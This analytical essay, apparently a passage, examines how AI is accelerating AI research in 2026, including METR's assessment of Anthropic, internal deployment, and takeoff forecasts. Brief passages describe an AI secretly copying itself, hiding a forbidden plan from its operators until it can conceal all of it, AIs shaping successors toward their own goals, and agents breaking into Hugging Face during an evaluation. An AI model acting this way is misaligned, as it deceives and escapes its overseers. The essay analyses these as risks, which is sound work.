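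The measured acceleration could also reflect a single jump. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds an extra 9 points, that year's progress is 1.9 times the usual amount, but the next year's gain may return to 10 points. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support this explanation, with one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make it less plausible, because the gains continued after the jump. Adding the latest unreleased model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

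The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A return to normal progress would then account for part of the increase.

METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

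METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. If METR is right about the cause, the acceleration came mostly from AI helping people. This fits Drexler's expectation that the feedback would begin well before any system could improve itself.

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

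*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose capability used to rise 10 points a year, 5 from compute and 5 from algorithms. To double this to 20 points with compute still adding 5, algorithms have to add 15, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

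Algorithmic progress requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model that weights the two equally, and assumes that AI has not changed how fast this computing power grows. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

This step is sensitive to how well labour can replace experiments. In the production function with a ceiling, a ρ of −0.4, close to the estimate for American manufacturing, would raise the labour needed to triple the pace from 9 to about 22 times. With a ρ of −1, no amount of labour would be enough, because the pace could at most double. If the pace of algorithmic progress did triple without extra experiments, that would rule out the strictest version of the computing bottleneck.

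Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes progress faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, so it needs more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Suppose steady progress used to require 40% more research input each year. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, the company has made 15 months of algorithmic progress, nine months more than it otherwise would have. It now needs about 29% more research input than its old growth would have provided. If labour has to supply all of the extra input, the required uplift rises from about 6 times to a little over 10.

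Cotra's own figure is also about 10, but she calls it very uncertain. The final step could easily change it. In the same example, if research input had been doubling every year instead of growing by 40%, the required uplift would be about 18.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher a ten-person team, which would lose time to coordination. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

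### What staff reported

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their work roughly 12-fold. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

Speed gains can also overstate gains in value. In METR's May survey, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. If the ratio of value to speed were the same in the Slack polls, working 12 times faster would make the work about 6 to 8 times as valuable. The ratio could well be lower at such speeds, because people tend to do the most valuable work first and spend the time they save on less valuable work.

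Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. For researchers to become 12 times as productive across their whole job, AI has to take over at least 92% of the work they used to do. But Claude led only about 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, and none of the work was autonomous. A 12-fold gain is easier to reconcile with that share if staff were thinking of the tasks where they use AI most. The same reasoning casts doubt on Cotra's tenfold uplift, which would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work, unless researchers can replace much of what remains with cheap experiments.

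In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in March, but Redwood Research considered a true fourfold speed-up across all their activities very unlikely.

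Some of this scepticism goes back to METR's trial in early 2025, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up on a small set of the trial's tasks, METR (2025) found that an AI agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. One possible explanation for the developers' mistake is that such code looks finished, so the hours still needed to correct it are easy to overlook.

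That trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR's later transcript study found time savings from AI, and its fixed-task experiment found further gains from a newer model. The 2025 trial is more useful as a warning about self-reports. If people who perceived a 12-fold gain were overestimating by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the real gain would be roughly eightfold, which is still large. But people might misjudge a large gain by more than a small one.

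### Extra experiments and extra staff

Anthropic would need much less labour if it also ran more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that an increase in experiments is likely, because AI that makes researchers more productive also makes the compute for their experiments more valuable. A company that can write the code for ten times as many experiments has a strong reason to find chips to run them. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since training the final model and testing ideas for it are separate uses of chips.

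Tadepalli uses a model in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing for research and development has an exponent of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra computing.

Those shares depend on how much computing Anthropic could move to research. Chips are expensive, and chips used for experiments can't also serve customers or train the next model. If AI multiplied labour by four but Anthropic could only double its research computing, labour would account for about 71% of the speed-up, and AI's share of the total acceleration would be about 57%.

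The extra computing also may not be a rival explanation. If Anthropic moved chips to research only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the whole effect. But a government cap on research computing would still remove much of the acceleration, which is why Tadepalli thinks the argument favours such caps.

Extra experiments would bring the estimates of labour uplift much closer together. The table assumes that chips and algorithms each used to supply half of overall progress, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that ideas have not become harder to find.

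| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed without extra experiments | Labour needed if experiments grow by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times | 5 times |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI. In the last column, that speed-up requires 2.4 times the labour, which is consistent with the uplift of more than 2 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output. That estimate was for the second quarter of 2026, and newer models had probably increased the uplift by October. Even so, an uplift of 3 or 4 fits the August automation figures better than one of 10.

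Hiring could account for a smaller part of the acceleration. Under the table's assumptions, doubling the research staff on top of Anthropic's existing growth would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is a little under a quarter of the measured acceleration, close to the 20% that METR left for causes other than AI. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that adding a person helps as much as making an existing person work twice as fast.

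None of this shows that AI research has become self-sustaining. In the simple feedback model, software progress at 2.4 times the old pace requires an a × r (the automated share times the returns to research) of about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. METR's main estimate also compares one period with another, so it can show that the pace rose but not whether it will keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

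### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The difference between a speed-up of 1.7 and one of 2 matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing the risks of its models, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the July 2026 version as setting two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

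Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvements.

A private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With uncertainty this large, a figure of 1.97 gives almost no information about whether the true speed-up was above or below two.

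METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already met it.

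Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% quicker than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold speed-up would be only about 1.6-fold under the policy. Tadepalli's argument also makes the second condition harder to judge, since part of the acceleration may have come from computing power that Anthropic bought because of AI.

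In its May review, METR had identified a more basic weakness in the reasoning of Anthropic's February risk report. The report focused on AI fully automating research and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before then. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses this weakness better than one based on full automation, but a company can apply it only if it can measure that pace.

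### One company and the field

Anthropic's data show that a company can probably double its pace with the AI of 2026 while people still direct the work, but not how many companies have done so. Other developers have different models, staff and chips, and may use AI less in their research. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from before the announcement of Claude Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering by about 1.6 times at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests that the two companies had similar speedups in early 2026, but it is one observer's estimate and covers only engineering.

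A single company can also speed up by catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best model improves by 10 points a year on some index, and one company starts the year 9 points behind. If that company draws level by copying others' methods, its models improve by 19 points, 1.9 times as much as the best model, even though the frontier has moved no faster. Catching up may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration, since its progress was slow before late 2025. The 1.4 estimate with all developers included is also consistent with this, although METR offered different explanations for that figure.

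## Internal deployment and research services on the market

Anthropic's acceleration could stay at Anthropic or spread to its competitors, depending partly on who can use the AI that caused it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its AI systems inside the company, including systems it has not released. A developer can instead let other firms use its systems, either by selling access to a model that runs on the developer's servers or by publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough chips can then run and modify a model whose weights are published.

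Most developers use their AI systems internally before offering them on the market. Chan and colleagues observe this order for systems relevant to AI research. How much it matters depends on how long the internal stage lasts and how much research a company gets done in that time.

### Drexler on spread and concentration

In section 33 of his 2019 report, Drexler argued that research capacity would be spread widely. He found it hard to imagine a plausible scenario in which more AI capability was confined "in a box" than existed outside it. Any design is software that people can copy, train on different data and use for different jobs. AI technologies and applications were also becoming more diverse, so he thought it unlikely that one general-purpose system would ever contain a world-class research process.

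This argument is about a single system and applies less to companies. A company with a tenth of the world's AI computing would have far less capability than everyone else combined, but it could still own a research system that no competitor could match.

Drexler wrote in section 34 that AI research was spread across many independent groups and could stay that way even with strong automation. But he also expected automation to increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources. If those tools improved quickly and sharply accelerated progress, wide gaps could open between competing groups and concentrate strong capabilities in a leader. The research tasks would look much the same whether capabilities were dispersed or concentrated, because one company can own many separate services.

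The two sections are consistent, but Drexler didn't predict in them which outcome was more likely. He saw possible benefits in both outcomes. Concentration might make advanced AI easier to control, while dividing complementary capabilities between organisations might make those organisations more transparent to one another.

### Who gets faster

An example shows what a developer gains and loses by selling its research system. Suppose ten equal developers each make 10 useful findings a year. Each also picks up 20% of what the other nine find, through papers, job moves and copying, for a total of 28. One of them then builds a research system that triples its users' output.

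| Who uses the system | Findings available to its developer | Findings available to each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28 | 28 |
| Only the developer | 48 | 32 |
| Only the developer, which also hides its findings | 48 | 26 |
| All ten | 84 | 84 |
| All ten, but serving the others costs the developer a third of its own output | 74 | 82 |

Keeping the system to itself gives the developer a lead, but selling it makes everyone faster, including the developer, because nine faster rivals produce much more for it to learn from. If the developer hides its findings as well as its system, the rivals end up slower than they were before the system existed. Few companies would choose the outcome in the last row, where the developer makes more progress than it would have made alone but its customers overtake it.

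The benefit of selling depends on how much firms duplicate one another's work. If ten firms each test 10 ideas chosen at random from a list of 100, they cover about 65 of them. If they all ask the same model to rank the list and each test its top 10, they cover only 10. Suppose this overlap cuts the share of useful findings that firms pick up from one another from 20% to 10%. The developer's total in the last row then falls to 47, below the 48 it would have had by keeping the system.

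Internal deployment causes a different kind of duplication, because rivals have to rediscover whatever the leader hides. The leader can at least avoid duplication among its own agents by assigning them different ideas, if it can coordinate them well. Some of the duplicated work is still useful, because independent repetition exposes mistakes.

A proposal that Willison (2026) published on his weblog is meant to slow self-improvement. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but could still sell it to others, who could use it for that purpose. In the example, each rival would then have 80 findings, compared with 32 if the developer kept the system to itself. The proposal would therefore remove the leader's advantage without initially slowing the field, though the ban would pass to any rival that took the lead.

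Publishing weights or research code spreads findings further, since other people can build on them directly. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and plans to publish openly. One of its earlier open-source systems, ShinkaEvolve, found a better way to balance work between the parts of a "mixture-of-experts" model, which activates only some of its parts for each input. Sakana AI argues that self-improvement can work with modest computing and become a public good rather than a "winner-take-all asset". Its results are encouraging for narrow problems where a program can score each attempt with little computing. They are weaker evidence that developers with modest computing can keep up with the frontier, where the most useful experiments may be large.

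### Reasons to withhold and to sell

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for themselves. The researchers were not a random sample, and 157 others declined or didn't respond.

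The most common reason for withholding, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling access would give competitors a tool for catching up. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six participants raised security or the risk of capabilities spreading. Selling access may give away some of the ability itself, because a competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

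Money was the main reason for selling, and it also came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely secrecy is, because companies need to raise billions every year and investors want growing revenue. Others argued that customers know their own fields better than an AI company does, so they can find valuable uses it would miss.

The revenue is large enough to matter for research, because it pays for more computing. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic, the faster-growing company, becoming a larger part of the total. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public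 in October. Investors in a listed company would probably object if it stopped selling its best product.

This incentive could weaken as progress speeds up. Suppose the chips a company uses to serve customers this year earn enough to buy twice as many next year. Selling is worthwhile if a chip today is less than twice as useful to the company's research as a chip next year. A company that expects research to accelerate sharply within months may decide that next year's chips will arrive too late. The open market of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do during a rapid takeoff, and Drexler's account of how acceleration could concentrate capabilities becomes more plausible.

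Safety testing also affects the choice. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. If rules require tests before release but not before internal use, a company can use a model for research while outsiders wait for it. Stricter release rules would then widen the gap between the company and everyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment, which would reduce this side effect but slow the company's research.

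Companies also have options between full secrecy and open sale. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected a developer to keep its largest model to itself and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. A developer can also share an unreleased model with selected partners. A startup might build a research service on it, but the developer would still decide who could use the model.

### Release delays and open-weight gaps in 2026

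The delay between internal use and release is hard to measure because companies rarely announce when their staff get a new model. One clue is an OpenAI chart in which daily spending on AI per researcher stayed at around $150 to $165 from June into July 2026, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the delay would have been a little over a month, since OpenAI dated the model's system card September. Staff may have used earlier versions before then, and new tools could also explain part of the increase.

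Even if the guess is right, that delay is much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that delays had grown. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, the public learned of the advance but couldn't yet use the model for research.

Models with published weights were further behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May analysis by Edwards and Emberson that put these models four months behind the best closed ones.

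Comparing only public models leaves out unreleased ones. If a company's internal model is six weeks ahead of its public one, an open model four months behind the public frontier is five and a half months behind the internal one. Benchmarks may also understate the gap in research ability if developers of open models tune more heavily to the tests.

Organizations with equally good models would still do research at different speeds if they had different amounts of computing. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A university with the same model and a thousandth of the computing could run only thousands, though even that would transform its research.

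New companies can enter if investors or larger firms supply the computing power. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build self-improving AI, had raised more than $650 million with fewer than 30 employees, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). Another startup, Discovery Loop, planned to use computing power from Google and to apply its automated research system first to improving its own AI designs. Small companies can therefore have the same reasons as large ones to keep their best tools to themselves. People also carry knowledge between companies. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

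Secrets can also escape through security breaches. Mowshowitz describes how security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack through weaknesses in other companies' software. A hostile intruder might have learned about research methods there without gaining access to a model. Such leaks would shorten a leader's advantage, but nobody can count on them to happen in time.

### What outsiders can see

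When a model is on sale, anyone can test it. METR and Epoch AI could compare public models on research tasks without relying on the developers' claims. If a model's weights are published, outsiders can study and modify its internal workings, although the weights don't reveal all the data and methods used to produce it.

Outsiders know much less about internal research. OpenAI argued in September that the public needs to understand how its most capable systems drive research inside the company. It said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a wider set of measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a capabilities index. These disclosures are useful, but OpenAI chose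 what to measure and publish.

*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered an October report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. TIME called the report "a rare look" at this work. Access for outside evaluators helps but has limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

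In the October assessment that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, METR had the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted information. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

If Anthropic was right that the redacted evidence would help its competitors, they hadn't yet discovered all of it, and secrecy was preserving part of Anthropic's lead. Secrecy may also have slowed the field. Publishing Anthropic's best methods would give outsiders better evidence about a takeoff but could also speed it up. A company could instead give sensitive details to a regulator or auditor and publish only the conclusions, though the public would then have to trust whoever read the details.

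Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. European law may reach further in some respects. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats AI research as one of many internal uses and finds that some of the Act's provisions seem to concern internal deployment generally.

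The missing information includes how carefully companies supervise these systems. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who co-wrote the review, told Fortune that companies had often not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Only the company's own staff or an auditor can notice a fault in an unreleased research system, because it has no customers to notice the fault and complain.

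### How steady progress can look like a jump

If a company releases every model two months after its staff start using it, outsiders see progress at the same rate, two months late. If the delay grows, progress looks slower than it is, and a sudden release then makes it look faster.

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 2 points a month on some index. At the start of a year, the public has the model that staff had two months earlier. The company then becomes more secretive, and the delay grows to eight months by the end of the year. The internal model gains 24 points during the year, but the public model gains only 12, or six months of progress. Outsiders might conclude that progress has halved. If the company then returns to a two-month delay, the public model gains 12 points in a day, as much as in the previous year.

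Progress inside the company has been gradual, but the release could still cause a sudden jump in progress among its competitors. Every customer that uses the model for research gets six months of improvement at once.

Acceleration can have a similar effect even when the delay stays fixed. In the hypothetical takeoff described earlier, AI ability first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time. At the starting pace, a three-month delay makes the internal model about 1.7 times as capable as the public one. By the end of the tenth doubling, public models are still three months behind, but those months now cover almost four doublings, so the internal model is about 15 times as capable.

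Outsiders could tell a delayed release from a real discontinuity if they knew when each model entered internal use and how it scored at the time. A company could give those dates and scores to a regulator without revealing how it built the models. If several developers reported that their internal scores had risen smoothly, that would be good evidence that a public jump came from release decisions. A sharp rise at all of them within days of a single model's internal debut would need another explanation.

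## Comparison with intelligence-explosion and slow-takeoff models

Steady progress inside a company can look like a jump to outsiders, but some theorists expect a real jump, in which one system quickly surpasses everything else. Others expect AI to transform the economy for years before it becomes vastly superhuman. Most of these takeoff models predate the language models that now do AI research.

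### One machine or a whole economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and AI put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply nearly all the effort at first. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so effort grows with ability. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if it falls. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near human level, for example because a system with plenty of hardware lacked only one insight. He therefore considered a slow takeoff unlikely.

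In these terms, as AI software improves, its recalcitrance rises if r, the returns to research, is below 1 and falls if r is above 1.

Almost any takeoff fits Bostrom's fraction, because the only way to measure recalcitrance is to see how much progress a given effort produces. The fraction applies equally well to one machine, a company or the world. Bostrom's predictions come from his separate arguments about how recalcitrance would behave.

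Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for a local intelligence explosion. In early writing quoted in *Lossy self-improvement*, he describes recursion as what happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Such a "seed AI" would start to benefit from this only once it had some general intelligence, whereas the feedback Drexler describes has no such threshold.

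The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that groups which specialise and trade accumulate them faster than any group working alone. On this view, one team's AI could pull ahead only by out-innovating the rest of the world, including everyone else's AI. Yudkowsky thought this might happen because a few deep insights into the design of minds could plausibly matter more than a vast stock of ordinary knowledge, which Hanson doubted. They disagreed mainly about whether one team could pull ahead, rather than about speed. Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks instead of years, but expected the economy to speed up as a whole.

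Language models provide some support for both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Training them took an enormous amount of human text, and several companies built models with similar abilities within months of one another. Both facts fit Hanson's view. But one fairly simple design learned to translate, write code and run experiments, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

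Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defines takeoff by its effect on the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

If output grows by 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 100% in successive years, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because output more than doubles over the first four years, before it doubles in a single year. This holds even though the whole acceleration takes six years. If growth instead goes from 3% to 5%, then 10%, then 100%, the takeoff is fast, because output doubles in one year without first doubling over four.

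Christiano's test measures world output rather than AI ability. The smooth 18-month takeoff described earlier, in which AI ability grows a thousandfold, would count as fast under this test unless AI had already doubled world output over the preceding years. A takeoff can therefore be both continuous in Drexler's sense and fast in Christiano's.

Christiano's main argument is that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and doesn't imply that the danger is remote. In November 2026, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%.

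### The AI 2027 forecast and its successor

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and nearly automates coding in early 2027. The leading company then goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. A Chinese rival, which has stolen the leader's model, stays a few months behind.

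In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained the numbers behind that year. For each milestone, they estimated how long people alone would need to reach the next one with a fixed stock of chips, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | about 4 years |
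| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

In the forecast, the superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because experiments still take time and people still choose them. The next stage requires 19 years of human research, which would take about nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up and about four weeks at 250-fold. Because the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold during this stage, the forecast is four months.

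These figures are very uncertain, despite the specific dates. The 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. AI automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It is central to the model because faster coding helps less and less once the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run. If taste improves enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time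 than the last.

With median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last when taste is the only thing improving, but the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The model also includes growth in computing power, which shortens the slowest takeoffs. Its median takeoff is slower than the median in *AI 2027*, though it gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as that median.

The new model also moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using median settings for both models. About two years of that five-year delay came from assuming less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the help from AI at intermediate levels. Including computing power for experiments in the model added roughly another year.

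### Where Drexler agrees and differs

| Model | Speed | Continuity | Locality | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Probably minutes to years | Left open | A fast takeoff favours one project | Growing optimisation power against low recalcitrance |
| Yudkowsky | Very fast | Small steps with abrupt consequences | Local | An AI that redesigns itself |
| Hanson | Potentially very fast | Mostly many small improvements | Distributed | Innovation and trade across the economy |
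| Christiano | Years of rapid growth before explosive growth | Continuous | Mostly distributed | Competition to make AI useful |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast | About a year from superhuman coding | Steep but unbroken | One company, with a rival months behind | AI doing software research |
| AI Futures Project's later model | Months to many years | Steep or gradual, without built-in jumps | Models the leading project | Coding, then research taste, with growing computing |
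| Drexler | Left open | Leans towards continuous | Leans towards distributed | Task-by-task automation of research |

Drexler commits to only one of the four columns, the driver, so he could accept most of the timetable in *AI 2027*. A one-year takeoff would be consistent with his model. In both accounts, companies automate some research tasks before others, people keep choosing experiments for a while, and research speeds up before any machine works without them. The accounts differ mainly over what improves. In *AI 2027*, successive versions of one company's AI take over the entire research process and, in the ending where the race continues, shape their successors to serve their own goals. In Drexler's model, a body of tools and methods improves, and people still decide which systems to build from it.

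Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion can also begin with ordinary automation. In a written discussion of *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he described one possible path among many, in which an AI tentatively helps with a dozen internal experiments at DeepMind. The next generation works on itself, the company gives it ten times the computing power, and a more general successor secretly builds a copy elsewhere. Drexler's account has the same first step, so the automation of 2026 is weak evidence for choosing between them.

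### Can smooth progress have sudden consequences?

Yudkowsky accepts that any advance will be continuous on some level, but denies that this makes its effects gradual. He argues that a system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%. A nearly self-sustaining nuclear reactor preceded the first self-sustaining one by only about an hour. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but cannot build a spaceship that gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

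Thresholds outside the AI can have the same effect. An AI that can hide only 95% of a forbidden plan from its operators has good reason to wait until it can hide all of it. Economic barriers matter too. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval is the slow step. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay on trend until advanced AI abruptly ended it, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

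Steady growth in one quantity can also produce a sharp change in another without any hidden plan. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing roughly 4.1-fold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach about $6 trillion at the end of 2029 and $95 trillion two years later, which is close to current annual world output. The growth in AI revenue would be steady throughout, but it would barely show in a plot of world output until the last two or three years.

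Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers are trying to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. If so, weaker systems will cause smaller versions of the later problems, giving people warning and practice. Christiano expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world where crazy things were already happening and people were probably alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that the world's response to Covid gave little reason to expect people to use such warnings well.

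This reply is strongest for failures that people can see. It doesn't help with an AI that conceals what it can do, and it depends on people having time to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November. A weaker system gave a warning and a government responded, but the lawsuit came four months later. *AI 2027* allows the same four months for the whole step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. A continuous takeoff might give plenty of warnings and still leave people too little time to act on most of them.

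### Forecasts against events

*AI 2027* is easier to check than the older models because it gives dates and quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, with AI's contribution to software research further behind than the other measures. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then.

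Much of that swing came from replacing guesses with a better measurement, though new models may explain part of it. In the August forecast, three methods, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates for automated coding. Their agreement was weaker evidence for the forecast than it seemed, because the group chose the settings for all three.

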